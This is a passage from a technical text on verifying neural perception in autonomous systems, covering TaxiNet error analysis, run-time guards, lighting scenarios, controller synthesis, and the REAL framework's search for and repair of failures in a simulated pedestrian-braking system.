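Each probability in the table is estimated from a finite number of images. The researchers therefore used another program, FACT, to calculate confidence intervals for the two system-level probabilities from the image counts, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. FACT could not analyze more than these three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM needs less than a tenth of a second for a run ten times as long. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that sampling error could shift the 0.91% by about 0.1 percentage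 points either way at the 95% level. FACT's intervals should be somewhat wider because they are deliberately conservative.

The entries that matter most near the edge are the least certain, because only 629 images come from the outer right band and 398 from the outer left, compared with 4,084 from the centre. Some errors never occurred in the data, such as an estimate of "right" for an aircraft in the outer left band. The model assigns these errors a probability of zero, although an error that occurs in 0.7% of cases would have about a 6% chance of not appearing in 398 images. FACT could complete only one comparison, for the heading requirement over an even shorter run, and in that case allowing for such unseen errors hardly changed the interval.

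The 0.91% figure may not be a good prediction for a real aircraft, even though its interval is narrow. The bands are so wide that three bad decisions take the aircraft from the centre line to the grass, whereas a real controller would probably make many steering decisions over that distance. The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, and draws new errors at every step.

Analysts can avoid the bands by sampling whole runs. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for this kind of analysis, does so with TaxiNet and a controller that steers in proportion to the estimated position and heading. The aircraft starts 5 m from the line at an angle of 10 degrees, and random noise corrupts every image. After 100 m of taxiing, the aircraft must be within 1 m of the line with a probability of at least 90%, and the system fails this requirement. The requirement is far stricter than staying within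 8 m, so the same network could fail it and still keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

### A guard that rejects doubtful images

Some of TaxiNet's errors can be predicted from the network's internal values. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in these values that accompany bad estimates (those off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees). One rule, which combines eight conditions on the values of particular nodes, applied to 755 of those images, and the estimate was bad for all of them.

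A run-time guard uses the rules that covered the most images. If an image matches one of these rules, the system discards the estimate and takes another picture. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts the run or switches to a safe mode. Adding the guard changes the system's architecture. Of the 11,108 images, the guard rejected 1,983 and passed 9,125 (82.1%).

| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
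| Position estimated in the right band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading estimated correctly | 70.0% | 76% |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway within three moves | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees within three moves | 1.7% | 0.8% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The aircraft leaves only after three bad decisions in a row, and the guard makes each of them less likely, so the reductions multiply and the effect is larger than one would expect from accuracy alone.

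The drawback is that the system sometimes aborts a run. If each new picture has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6%. A system that aborted after three consecutive rejections would therefore abort about 16% of runs of 30 steps. With a limit of ten, it would abort only about one run in a million, the order of magnitude that Păsăreanu and colleagues report.

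But successive pictures are not independent, because the second shows almost the same stretch of taxiway as the first, in the same light and through the same lens. The guard's rules depend on values that the network computes from the image, so nearly identical images will usually produce the same result. In the extreme case, where every new picture gives the same result as the first, the system would abort 17.9% of runs at the first step, however many attempts it was allowed. The true figure lies between one in a million and 17.9%, and a table of single-image errors is not enough to determine it.

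The model also assumes that the aircraft stands still while the camera takes another image. A moving aircraft would at least get a different view, but nothing would correct its course in the meantime. The guard passed 95% of the images in which the aircraft pointed left but only 79% of those in which it pointed straight ahead, and the model uses the average, 82.1%, for both.

### Daylight and darkness

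Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their probabilities assume that the distribution of images stays the same over time and that the test images are a representative sample from it. Both assumptions belong in D. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much depends on these assumptions by dividing Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and calculating a separate confusion matrix for each group.

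TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet gave the right estimate for 964 bright images and "centred but pointing left" for 44. For dark images, the counts were 499 and 621. The "pointing left" error starts the most likely path off the taxiway. The combined table averages the two conditions and gives this error a probability of 0.304, which is too high for bright images and too low for dark ones.

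Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of violating either requirement over 40 steps, in two periods of 20. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%, and they assumed the worst about the remaining 10%.

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
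| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled | Pooled | 30.7% |

"Pooled" uses a single confusion matrix for all images, which is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random at every step. The result happens to be close to the average of 3.0% and 55.1%, so it might serve as a forecast for an airport where half the runs are in the dark. But it is ten times too high for a run in daylight and much too low for one in the dark. Lighting also explains part of the dependence between successive images, because a run that starts in the dark usually stays dark for a while.

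An operator could respond by limiting the operational design domain to daylight. Even then, a 3.0% probability of failure over 40 steps would be far too high for an aircraft. Watson and colleagues, however, advise taking such figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are so coarse.

### Combining scenarios

Watson and colleagues call a period under one condition a scenario, such as 20 steps in bright light. PRISM analyses each scenario once for every possible starting state and produces a summary with two parts. The vector b contains the probability of a violation during the scenario for each starting state. The matrix A contains the probability of ending in each of the safe states. If one scenario follows another, the violation probabilities for the pair are

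b₁ + A₁b₂

The first term covers violations in the first scenario. The second covers aircraft that complete the first scenario safely and then fail in the next, and accounts for where the first scenario left them.

In a small example from the paper, a system has two safe states. If it starts a scenario in state 1, it violates the requirement with probability 0.2, ends in state 1 with probability 0.6 and ends in state 2 with probability 0.2. If it starts in state 2, the probability of a violation is 0.1. A system that starts in state 1 and goes through the scenario twice therefore violates the requirement with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34, which is less than the 0.40 given by doubling the probability of a violation in one scenario from state 1.

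This also helps explain why the order of light and dark matters. Most aircraft are probably close to the line when darkness falls after a bright period, but many of those still on the taxiway after a dark period are probably well off the line when the light returns.

Often nobody knows the order in advance. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the starting state that each scenario preserves. If every scenario that starts under the condition has a violation probability of at most ε, and the aircraft that come through it safely meet the condition again, then k scenarios in any order have a violation probability of at most

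1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For daylight alone, the condition found has ε = 0.01, which limits the probability over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, the example has ε = 0.306, and the limit reaches 84% after five scenarios. The rule is sound, but a limit that high is of little use.

The method also needs a list of conditions and a set of images for each. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work. Within a scenario, the method still treats errors at successive steps as independent once the aircraft's state is known, so it does not account for a patch of worn paint that misleads the network for several seconds.

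In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) deal with conditions that were not in the original data. They replace each error probability with an interval and calculate the worst result that any values in the intervals allow. They then collect runs in the new environment and estimate how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within the same intervals. This gives a nested claim that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system in the new environment satisfies the property with a probability of at least 1 − β. They tested the method on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, not on TaxiNet. If engineers built the intervals from TaxiNet's daytime errors, its errors in the dark would almost certainly lie outside them. The confidence would then drop to nearly zero, which should warn an operator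 not to extend the daytime claim to the night.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the aircraft safe

All these methods start from the network's measured errors and calculate what happens to the aircraft. Engineers can instead calculate which errors the aircraft can tolerate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave TaxiNet out of the model and let the estimates take any value at any time. They then look for the weakest assumption about the estimates that guarantees safety. A network satisfies this assumption if and only if it keeps the aircraft safe.

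In the combined model of the controller and the aircraft, the algorithm first marks every state that violates a requirement. It then works backwards, marking every state from which the system can reach a violation before the next estimate arrives. When the assumption may refer only to estimates, the algorithm merges the states that the same sequence of estimates could have led to, and marks the merged state if any of its members is marked. Finally, it removes the marked states, and the remaining paths are the permitted sequences of estimates.

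With three position bands, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states, while the assumption has only seven. With 101 bands, they have 92,709 states and the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes about 80 seconds on a laptop.

If the assumption refers only to estimates, the system can check it during operation and stop when an estimate would break it. This guarantees that, in the model, the aircraft stays safe for every image and every network. The drawback is again that some runs are aborted. Păsăreanu and colleagues used TaxiNet's measured errors to calculate the probability that the network would break the assumption during a run, and found that it approaches 1 as runs get longer. The probability rises much more slowly for a more accurate version.

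The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. A network that estimated "centred and straight" at every step, whatever the image, would satisfy the assumption, because the modelled aircraft starts on the line and never drifts. In effect, the monitor calculates the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands so far. On a real taxiway, a crosswind or an underinflated tyre would soon make this calculation wrong, and the aircraft could leave the taxiway without the monitor detecting a problem.

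A version of the assumption that also refers to the aircraft's true state is more useful for testing. The researchers use it to derive requirements on single images. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points right, three of the nine possible estimates are acceptable: "centred, pointing right", "right of the line, straight" and "right of the line, pointing right". Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the correct response.

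In the five-band model, when the aircraft is in the inner band on the right and points right, TaxiNet identifies both position and heading correctly with a probability of only 34%, but the controller turns left with a probability of 76%. A plain accuracy target would therefore count many harmless errors as failures. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industrial partner uses these derived requirements to help decide what to require of the network.

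### A controller designed for the network's errors

If a network makes too many dangerous errors, engineers can also change how the controller responds to its output. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) introduces DeepDECS, a method that designs the controller automatically. Changing the controller, like adding the guard, changes the system's architecture.

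The paper's main example is a mobile robot that shares its route with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go on or wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 90%. Subject to that requirement, the designers want as few collisions and as little delay as possible, but these aims conflict.

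DeepDECS first measures the network's errors on test data, separately for predictions that pass a check and those that fail it. In the robot example, a prediction passes if the network's confidence, after a correction that makes it more realistic, is at least 80%. Of 49,000 test inputs, 28,843 passed. When there was no collision course, the network raised a false alarm in 5% of the cases that passed and 50% of those that failed. It missed 7% of real collision courses among the inputs that passed and 11% among those that failed.

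The controller can therefore respond to an alarm differently depending on the result of the check. DeepDECS puts the measured error rates into a Markov model of the robot, with the probability of waiting as a free parameter for each combination of prediction and check result, and searches for values that meet the 90% requirement. It keeps each solution it finds unless another has both fewer collisions and less delay.

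In a simplified example of such a search, the robot must avoid a collision in at least 90% of cases. The other machine is nearby 80% of the time, and the robot is then on a collision course 25% of the time, so a robot that never waited would collide in 20% of cases. If it waited after every alarm, it would avoid a collision in about 97% of cases but would wait 0.46 times on average. If it waited only after alarms that passed the check, it would wait 0.11 times on average but avoid a collision in only 87% of cases. If it also waited after about 36% of the alarms that failed the check, it would reach the required 90% with 0.22 waits on average. The network is equally accurate in all these cases, so whether the robot meets the requirement depends on the controller.

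Calinescu and colleagues also prove that some controller with perfect perception can achieve anything a controller with an imperfect network can. Engineers can therefore test the case of perfect perception first. If no controller meets the requirement even then, better training or controller design will not help, and they have to change the robot, its environment or the requirement. The researchers also prove that adding another check on the network's predictions never leads to a worse set of controllers, although every check has to be fast enough to run during operation.

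DeepDECS also relies on representative test data, so a controller designed around TaxiNet's errors in daylight could be badly wrong at night. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends the method to changing conditions. When the network is updated during operation, the system measures the network's errors again and synthesises a new controller. The representative data is then needed during operation instead of at design time, and the robot must obtain the correct answers in the new conditions before it can count the network's mistakes.

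## An automated braking system in simulation: finding and diagnosing violations

For the TaxiNet analyses, someone had to decide beforehand which conditions, such as bright and dark images, needed their own error table. Engineers often don't know which conditions matter until the system fails in one of them. Bennaceur and colleagues built a framework around such failures, called REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail). Engineers using it search for situations in which the system violates its requirement, work out what those situations have in common, and then change the system, the requirement or the domain assumptions.

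The example is an automated braking system with a learned pedestrian detector and a hand-written controller. The detector is the small version of YOLOv5, the family of networks that SMIRK also uses. It was trained on COCO, a large public collection of photographs, and attaches a confidence to each detection. The controller brakes when a detected pedestrian is within a preset safety threshold. The car drives through a simulated city in CARLA, an open-source simulator in which engineers can set the weather, the light and the behaviour of pedestrians. The requirement R is that the car avoid collisions with pedestrians.

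### Turning the domain into scenarios

REAL checks the requirement separately for each concrete setting of the domain, D(θ). Θ is the set of all values that θ can take.

A formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building expressions, determines what Θ contains. Its top rule is that a scenario consists of an actor, an environment and a behaviour, and further rules list the options for each. A much reduced version might be:

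- actor: adult or child
- environment: clear, rain or fog
- behaviour: crosses from the left or crosses from the right

This grammar produces 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 scenarios, few enough to simulate them all. Ten more parameters with three options each would raise the number to about 700,000.

An evolutionary search therefore chooses which scenarios to simulate. In grammatical evolution, the method used here, each candidate is a list of whole numbers, one for each choice in the grammar. The program divides each number by the number of options for that choice and uses the remainder to pick an option, counting from zero. With the grammar above, the list (7, 5, 2) gives remainders of 1, 2 and 0, which stand for a child, in fog, crossing from the left.

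The program then runs each scenario in CARLA and gives it a higher score if the car hits somebody, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily. It combines and randomly alters the highest-scoring lists to make new candidates, and repeats the cycle.

A run in which the car hits the pedestrian refutes D(θ), S ⊨ R for that θ, but a run without a collision doesn't prove it, because details such as software timing can vary between runs and D(θ) allows all these variations.

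### The admissibility test

The grammar guarantees that a scenario is well formed, but not that any car could get through it safely. If a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, even a perfect detector can't prevent the collision, because the car needs about 12 m to stop under hard braking. A search that rewards collisions will tend to produce many such scenarios.

REAL therefore uses a failure to revise the requirements, the assumptions or the system only if two conditions hold:

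D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ_valid(D(θ)) = true

Φ_valid, the admissibility test, covers physical plausibility, safety bounds and any limits the engineers have stated for the operational design domain (ODD). A failure is a valid violation if its scenario passes the test and spurious if it doesn't.

Such a test can change the results greatly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects figures from studies in which other simulated vehicles create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. The other vehicles were responsible for 151 of 192 accidents generated by one tool, AV-Fuzzer, according to a manual analysis. In another study, which placed vehicles at random and let them drive at constant speed, the other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 accidents.

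### Five experiments

Bennaceur and colleagues report five experiments, E0 to E4. Each varies a few parameters and keeps others constant.

| Experiment | What varied | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0: baseline | Pedestrian type, clothing, crossing direction, place on the map | 25 | Unreliable detection of both adults and children |
| E1: size | Adult or child | No number given | Consistently too little confidence to brake for children; adults comparatively stable |
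| E2: distance and direction | Long or short distance, from the left or right, adult or child | 15 for each of 8 combinations | Failures at short distance, including one involving an adult |
| E3: clothing | Brightness and contrast, adult or child | 15 for each pedestrian type | Late braking for an adult in bright clothing in at least one case; children unreliably detected |
| E4: fog | Adult or child, in 50% fog | 5 for each pedestrian type | Children consistently missed; adults occasionally detected late |

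The paper describes most of these failures in words and gives few counts. These descriptions are enough to show that the system doesn't always meet its requirements and that the problem with children is serious. If the detector missed the child in all five foggy runs, and the runs were independent, its true miss rate in that setting is at least 55% with 95% confidence. But for adults, "occasionally" in five runs could mean a single late detection.

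The runs with children in E4 provide hardly any evidence about fog, because the same detector had already failed to trigger braking for children in E1, where fog was not a variable. The evidence that fog impairs the detector comes from the five runs with adults and a substantial drop in the detector's confidence. Bennaceur and colleagues also report that the detector took longer to process each image in fog, which is odd because the network performs much the same calculations whatever the image shows. One possible explanation is that the simulator and the detector shared a laptop, and rendering the fog left less computing power for the detector. In that case, the delay comes from the test equipment and would not occur in a car.

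The baseline results raise a similar doubt, because some of the detector's failures may be due to CARLA's graphics. The detector was trained on photographs but had to find computer-generated people, and it was unreliable even with adults. The admissibility test can't remove these failures, because it examines the scenario and not how the simulator renders it. Bennaceur and colleagues list the simulator's fidelity among the threats to their results.

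Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, address this problem by running each test in several simulators. They call a failure valid only if it recurs in all of them. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping system leaves its lane on a curved road in two simulators but stays within it in a third. On average, 70% of the failures they found by searching with two simulators together were valid, compared with 47% for a single simulator. Agreement between simulators is useful evidence that a failure is real, but simulators can share a flaw, and a real failure may appear in only one simulator, for example because it models fog more realistically than the others.

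### From failures to obstacles

A list of failed runs doesn't explain why the car failed, so REAL uses obstacle analysis from KAOS, an established method in which engineers draw a tree of goals and the assumptions that support them. For this car, the goal of a safe crossing depends on detecting the pedestrian and braking in response. Detection in turn depends on the domain assumption PedestrianVisible.

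An obstacle is a condition O that prevents a goal from being achieved. Bennaceur and colleagues define it with two formulas:

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

In the failing setting, the system and its domain bring about a condition O, and the requirement is violated whenever O holds. Engineers look for one O that accounts for many failed runs, so that they can fix the cause instead of dealing with each run separately.

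An obstacle can satisfy both formulas without being useful. "The car hits the pedestrian" satisfies them but doesn't explain the collision. "The pedestrian is a child" explains more, but it doesn't imply a collision, since a better detector would recognise the child. For the implication to hold, O has to refer to this particular detector. For example, O could be that the pedestrian stays in the car's path and appears too small for the detector to reach the confidence needed for braking.

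Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures mainly by inspecting runs and experimental conditions by hand. The three classes were size (children), saliency (contrast and background clutter) and visibility (fog). They also mention failures with pedestrians crossing from left to right, but none of the three classes explains why the direction should matter.

The obstacle PedestrianSizeTooSmall can cause a failure even when the domain assumptions hold. A child who crosses in clear air is visible, so PedestrianVisible is true, but the car still fails. This is a counterexample to D, S ⊨ R, and the engineers have to change S if they want to keep the original claim. With the obstacle AdverseWeather, the assumption itself can be false, as in the example of the handbrake on a hot day, because a pedestrian isn't visible in sufficiently thick fog. The engineers first have to decide whether the car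 should drive in such fog at all.

Bennaceur and colleagues count failures in 50% fog as valid because cars may plausibly have to operate in it, but they also say that adverse weather challenges the visibility assumption. If that assumption is part of D and 50% fog makes it false, D doesn't admit the situation, and the failure is spurious by their own definition. If the situation is admissible, the assumption must be changed or removed from D. Part of the problem is that "visible" has no distance attached. The detector did find adults in this fog, if sometimes late, so they must have been visible from some distance. A usable assumption would state how far away a pedestrian must be visible, and to whom or what.

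The size obstacle also needs further testing. A child 1.1 m tall at a distance of 20 m takes up as much of the image's height as an adult of 1.76 m at 32 m. If size is the obstacle, the detector should miss that adult too. If it finds the adult, the cause is more likely to be the child's proportions or a shortage of children in the training photographs. E1 compared adults with children, which doesn't separate these explanations. The cause matters for the repair because a sharper camera would help with small pedestrians in general, whereas more pictures of children might help only with children.

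### Why the search cannot estimate a failure rate

An evolutionary search concentrates on scenarios that resemble earlier failures. If 300 of its 1,000 runs end in a collision, that 30% rate depends as much on the search and its scoring as on the car. The collision rate in ordinary traffic could be far lower.

Testers can correct for an unusual choice of scenarios if they know how they made it. Suppose that one real encounter in 100 involves a child in fog, but a tester uses this combination in half of 1,000 simulations. The car fails in 400 of those 500 runs and in five of the other 500, which gives a raw failure rate of 40.5%. Each run with a child in fog should count for only 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a run, and each of the others for 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The corrected estimate is

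(400 × 0.02 + 5 × 1.98) ÷ 1,000 = 1.8%

Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Li and colleagues name it as one of two ways to estimate the probability of rare failures with fewer tests. The other, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into more common steps. If the car comes within 10 m of a pedestrian in one encounter out of 100, within 2 m in one out of 100 of those cases, and hits the pedestrian in one out of 100 of those, the probability of a collision in any encounter is one in a million. A tester can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand runs.

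REAL's grammar lists the possible scenarios but not how often they occur in traffic. The search also doesn't provide the known sampling probabilities that importance sampling requires, because each new choice depends on earlier failures. The search therefore can't replace the probabilistic or measured evidence discussed in earlier sections.

Counting failures can mislead even without a target rate, because many of them may be the same failure. Li and colleagues cite a test campaign in which 52 of 330 scenarios ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The others differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

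A search that finds no failures doesn't prove much either, because a car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier version of it. For example, it could stop for a pedestrian at 15 m and still hit one at 25 m. Testers tend to assume that a car will pass the easier test if it passes the harder one, and Li and colleagues call this property "rationality". They tested eight open autopilots for rationality and for a related kind of consistency, and most failed to satisfy these properties.

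Bennaceur and colleagues don't claim to find every failure, and they say their evaluation wasn't designed to show that REAL is better than another requirements process. Showing that would take controlled comparisons with repeated runs, fixed test budgets and statistical analysis.

### Failures outside the grammar

A verifier for ACAS Xu can cover every input in a region because each input consists of a few numbers. A city street has no complete list of parameters, and a search can't target a factor that its grammar doesn't contain. In E0 to E4, nobody falls over in the road, no dog runs in front of the car and no cyclist gets in a pedestrian's way. Bennaceur and colleagues give these examples and say that each would require changes to the grammar, the admissibility test and the domain assumptions.

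They reply that engineers should treat the grammar as part of the requirements and extend it as they learn more. Their published code already supports additional actors, such as pets, and behaviours such as running. They kept the reported experiments simple to make the method clear.

E2 gives some support to this reply. When the car failed with an adult at short distance, the researchers suspected that the background had made the adult hard to pick out, a factor outside that experiment's parameters. They refined their assumptions about visual saliency, and E3 examined clothing. But the failure could draw attention to the background only because the simulated city already had backgrounds. A dog will never run into the road in CARLA unless somebody programs it, so engineers still need stakeholders, accident reports and experience on real roads to discover what the grammar lacks.

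### Who decides which failures count

Whoever sets the limits in the admissibility test has considerable power, because moving a limit can turn a violation into a spurious failure without any change to the car. Bennaceur and colleagues count 50% fog as inside the domain, but treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the engineers haven't stated the domain's limits precisely enough. Including 50% fog counts against their own system, so there is no reason to suspect them of hiding a failure, but a manufacturer under pressure to release a car might exclude it.

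It is also unclear how thick 50% fog is. *WeatherParameters.h*, the source file that defines the CARLA simulator's weather settings, contains a fog density from 0 to 100 and separate settings called FogDistance and FogFalloff. "50%" presumably refers to the density, but Bennaceur and colleagues don't state the other two values, and none of the three is a distance at which a driver can still see a pedestrian.

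Engineers can state the limit as a visibility, roughly the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of synthetic driving images, uses visibilities of about 165 m, 100 m and 50 m for light, moderate and dense fog. Verbal labels are less reliable. The Open Simulation Interface, a data format for driving simulation, classes visibilities from 50 m up to 200 m as thick fog, which includes *FogDrive*'s light fog.

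When visibility is V metres, an object d metres away keeps about exp(−3d/V) of its contrast. A pedestrian 20 m away keeps about 70% when the visibility is 165 m, but only 30% when it is 50 m. With a limit such as "visibility of at least 100 m", a customer or an inspector can check whether a failed scenario was inside the domain. As with the pass rule for a classifier, the team should fix this limit before it sees any results.

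Bennaceur and colleagues insist that stakeholders and engineers must decide together which failures are acceptable and where the domain ends, with automated analysis as an aid. However, no stakeholders took part in the evaluation, and the researchers chose the goals, assumptions and repairs themselves. They acknowledge that grouping failures by hand may be subjective, and they plan studies with practitioners.

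Written rules can at least make the judgement consistent. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, a paper of which Bennaceur is also an author, test two trained driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway. A second car, the adversary, learns to cause collisions, and a collision counts only if the adversary left the controller enough room to react. When the adversary is in front in the same lane, the required distance in metres is

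d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) ÷ 10 + 0.2 v_f + 5

where v_f is the speed of the following car and v_l that of the leading car, in metres per second. The first term assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the second allows a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the third is a minimum gap. If both cars travel at 25 m/s, the adversary may cut in 10 m ahead. If the controller's car is doing 29 m/s and the adversary 20 m/s, the required distance is about 55 m.

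A program checks every collision and rejects it if the adversary cut in too closely, braked too closely, or accelerated behind the controller's car in the same lane. The adversary earns a large reward only for collisions that pass. A genetic algorithm then replays the adversary's successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. When both approaches were limited to 4,000 tests, the two steps together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone. Another program sorted the roughly 200 distinct failures of each controller into about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes into a car alongside or failing to brake when the car ahead slows down. Bennaceur and colleagues recommend this kind of grouping as a starting point for obstacle analysis.

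The rules still depend on human choices. With a reaction time of one second instead of 0.2, the required distance at 25 m/s would be 30 m, and collisions after a cut-in at 20 m would no longer count. On a strict reading, a collision also doesn't count if the adversary did something unsafe at any earlier point in the run, even if the controller recovered and later made its own mistake. Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated the rules on 50 scenarios they labelled by hand, and they tested only two-vehicle situations in a two-dimensional simulator. But their assumptions are numbers and formulas, so a critic can change them and rerun the tests.

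Rules of this kind determine who is to blame for a collision, but the requirement may not be about blame. Li and colleagues assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, so they don't count a crash as the self-driving car's failure if another driver caused it by running a stop sign. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare autopilots. The braking system, however, is required to avoid collisions with pedestrians, with no exception for people who cross against a red light. Engineers who exclude such people from D should say so, because the car will encounter them on the road.

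## The same braking system: repair through the data, the model or the system architecture

Once engineers have decided that a failure counts, they can try to make the original claim true. Bennaceur and colleagues do this by keeping R and D as they are and replacing the specification S with a new one, S′, so that

D(θ), S′ ⊨ R

holds in the settings θ where the old system failed. They tried to reach such an S′ by changing the training data, the model and the system architecture.

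### What each route changes

The detector computes a function f, which takes an image and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Training uses examples drawn from a distribution P to pick f from the functions the network can compute with different weights. Hand-written code turns the output of f into a braking command.

A data change replaces P with another distribution, P′, and training the same network on examples from P′ produces a new function f′.

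A model change keeps P and obtains f′ in another way, for instance by using a larger network or by editing the weights directly, as in the provable repair of ACAS Xu.

A change to the system architecture leaves both P and f unchanged. Each image still produces the same boxes and confidences, but the car uses them differently. For example, a run-time guard like TaxiNet's might reject some of them.

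Changing a threshold can alter either the model or the system around it. Suppose the car brakes for pedestrians detected with at least 60% confidence, and the engineers lower this to 30%. They have changed f if the detector discards weaker detections, or the controller if the filtering happens there. The car behaves identically in both cases, so the distinction matters little here, but it matters much more when the choice is between retraining the detector and adding a radar.

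### Five mitigations

Bennaceur and colleagues report five mitigations, M1 to M5. M2 and M3 use fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on new examples. M5 revises the requirement and the domain assumptions.

| Mitigation | What they changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| M1: model | Medium-sized YOLOv5 network instead of the small one | Accuracy score up from 0.47 to 0.55; time per image up from 5.62 to 7.22 ms; late braking and violations at short distance |
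| M2: data | Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled instances of children | Collisions in previously failing scenarios down from 100% to 0% in nominal weather; successful braking in 50% fog up from 0% to 100% |
| M3: data | Fine-tuning on 50 labelled failures | Confidence up by less than 5%; failures with children and in fog remain |
| M4: system architecture | Proportional braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children down from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs); no more failures with adults when brightness varied |
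| M5: requirement and domain | Explicit visibility limits, thresholds for latency and confidence, graded braking guarantees | No measurement |

The accuracy score in M1 is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, draws tighter boxes around them and makes fewer false detections. Since it is an average, it can rise without the detector getting better at detecting small children.

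Bennaceur and colleagues blame the remaining violations in M1 on the larger network's extra 1.6 ms per image. This is hard to believe without more evidence. They don't state the car's speed, but at 50 km/h a car covers about 2 cm in 1.6 ms, compared with a stopping distance of about 12 m. To cover one metre in that time, it would have to travel at more than 600 metres per second.

The delay could still matter indirectly. If the controller reads the detector's output 20 times a second, a result that arrives just too late waits another 50 ms, during which the car covers 70 cm. Alternatively, the larger network may also need a child to be close before its confidence is high enough to trigger braking, or some short-distance scenarios may leave too little room for any car to stop. Running the small network with an artificial pause of 1.6 ms would be a simple test. If the car doesn't brake later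 than before, latency isn't the cause.

Bennaceur and colleagues also describe a version of the system with a different network design and adjusted thresholds. It missed fewer children but braked more often when there was no need to. That trade-off is much easier to believe than the one about latency, but they give no counts for it.

M2 has the best results, which fits the diagnosis that the training photographs contained too few children. But the new images came from CARLA-BSP, a collection of simulated pedestrians made with CARLA, the same simulator the researchers used to test the car. The original detector had learned from photographs and was unreliable even with adults in CARLA. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught it what CARLA's graphics look like as well as, or instead of, what children look like. The researchers could check this by fine-tuning another copy on 1,000 simulated adults.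 If the car also stopped hitting children with that copy, a shortage of children in the training data would not be the main cause. They could also repeat the test in a second simulator, as Sorokin and colleagues do to find out whether a failure is real.

In M3, the team used 90% of its 50 images for training (about 45) and 5% each for validation and testing (two or three each). Bennaceur and colleagues conclude that a few corrective examples can't fix a persistent gap. They may be right, but M2 and M3 differed in the source of the images as well as their number, and perhaps in the length of training. Fine-tuning on 100, 200 and 500 images from one source would show how many the detector needs.

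M4 improved the outcome without retraining, so the detector must often have had some confidence that a child was there, but not enough to trigger the original controller. The new controller can still only use what the detector provides, so if the detector gives a child in fog a confidence of 10%, the car will not brake. M4 made the car both react at a lower confidence and brake gently at first. The researchers didn't test full braking from 30% confidence, so it isn't clear how much the graded response contributed.

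The paper also gives no rate of unnecessary braking after M4, so the extent of this drawback is unknown. A car that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 contained a shadow or a signpost that the detector classified as a pedestrian with 30% confidence, the car would brake unnecessarily three or four times an hour. The requirement to avoid collisions with pedestrians doesn't rule this out, and even a car that never moved would meet it.

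### What the run counts allow

M4 is the only mitigation for which Bennaceur and colleagues report the number of runs. The system with M4 failed in two of 25 independent runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26% for its true failure rate. Even 26% is far below the 100% they report for the original system, so M4 does reduce failures in these scenarios, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

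A result of 0% also needs a run count. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the runs leave plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first three counts come from the experiments that found the failures, which used five runs per pedestrian type in fog, 15 for clothing and 25 for the baseline. If the researchers repeated the five foggy runs with children after M2, the car could still fail almost half the time despite the reported 100% success. If they repeated the 15 clothing runs with adults after M4, the car could still fail in up to 18% of such cases.

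The figures don't establish that M2 is better than M4 either. Suppose the team also ran 25 simulations of M2 without a collision. If the two repairs were equally good and two of the 50 runs failed, both failures would occur in M4's runs about a quarter of the time by chance. The runs may also provide less evidence than 50 independent tests would, because repeated simulations of one scenario differ only in small details.

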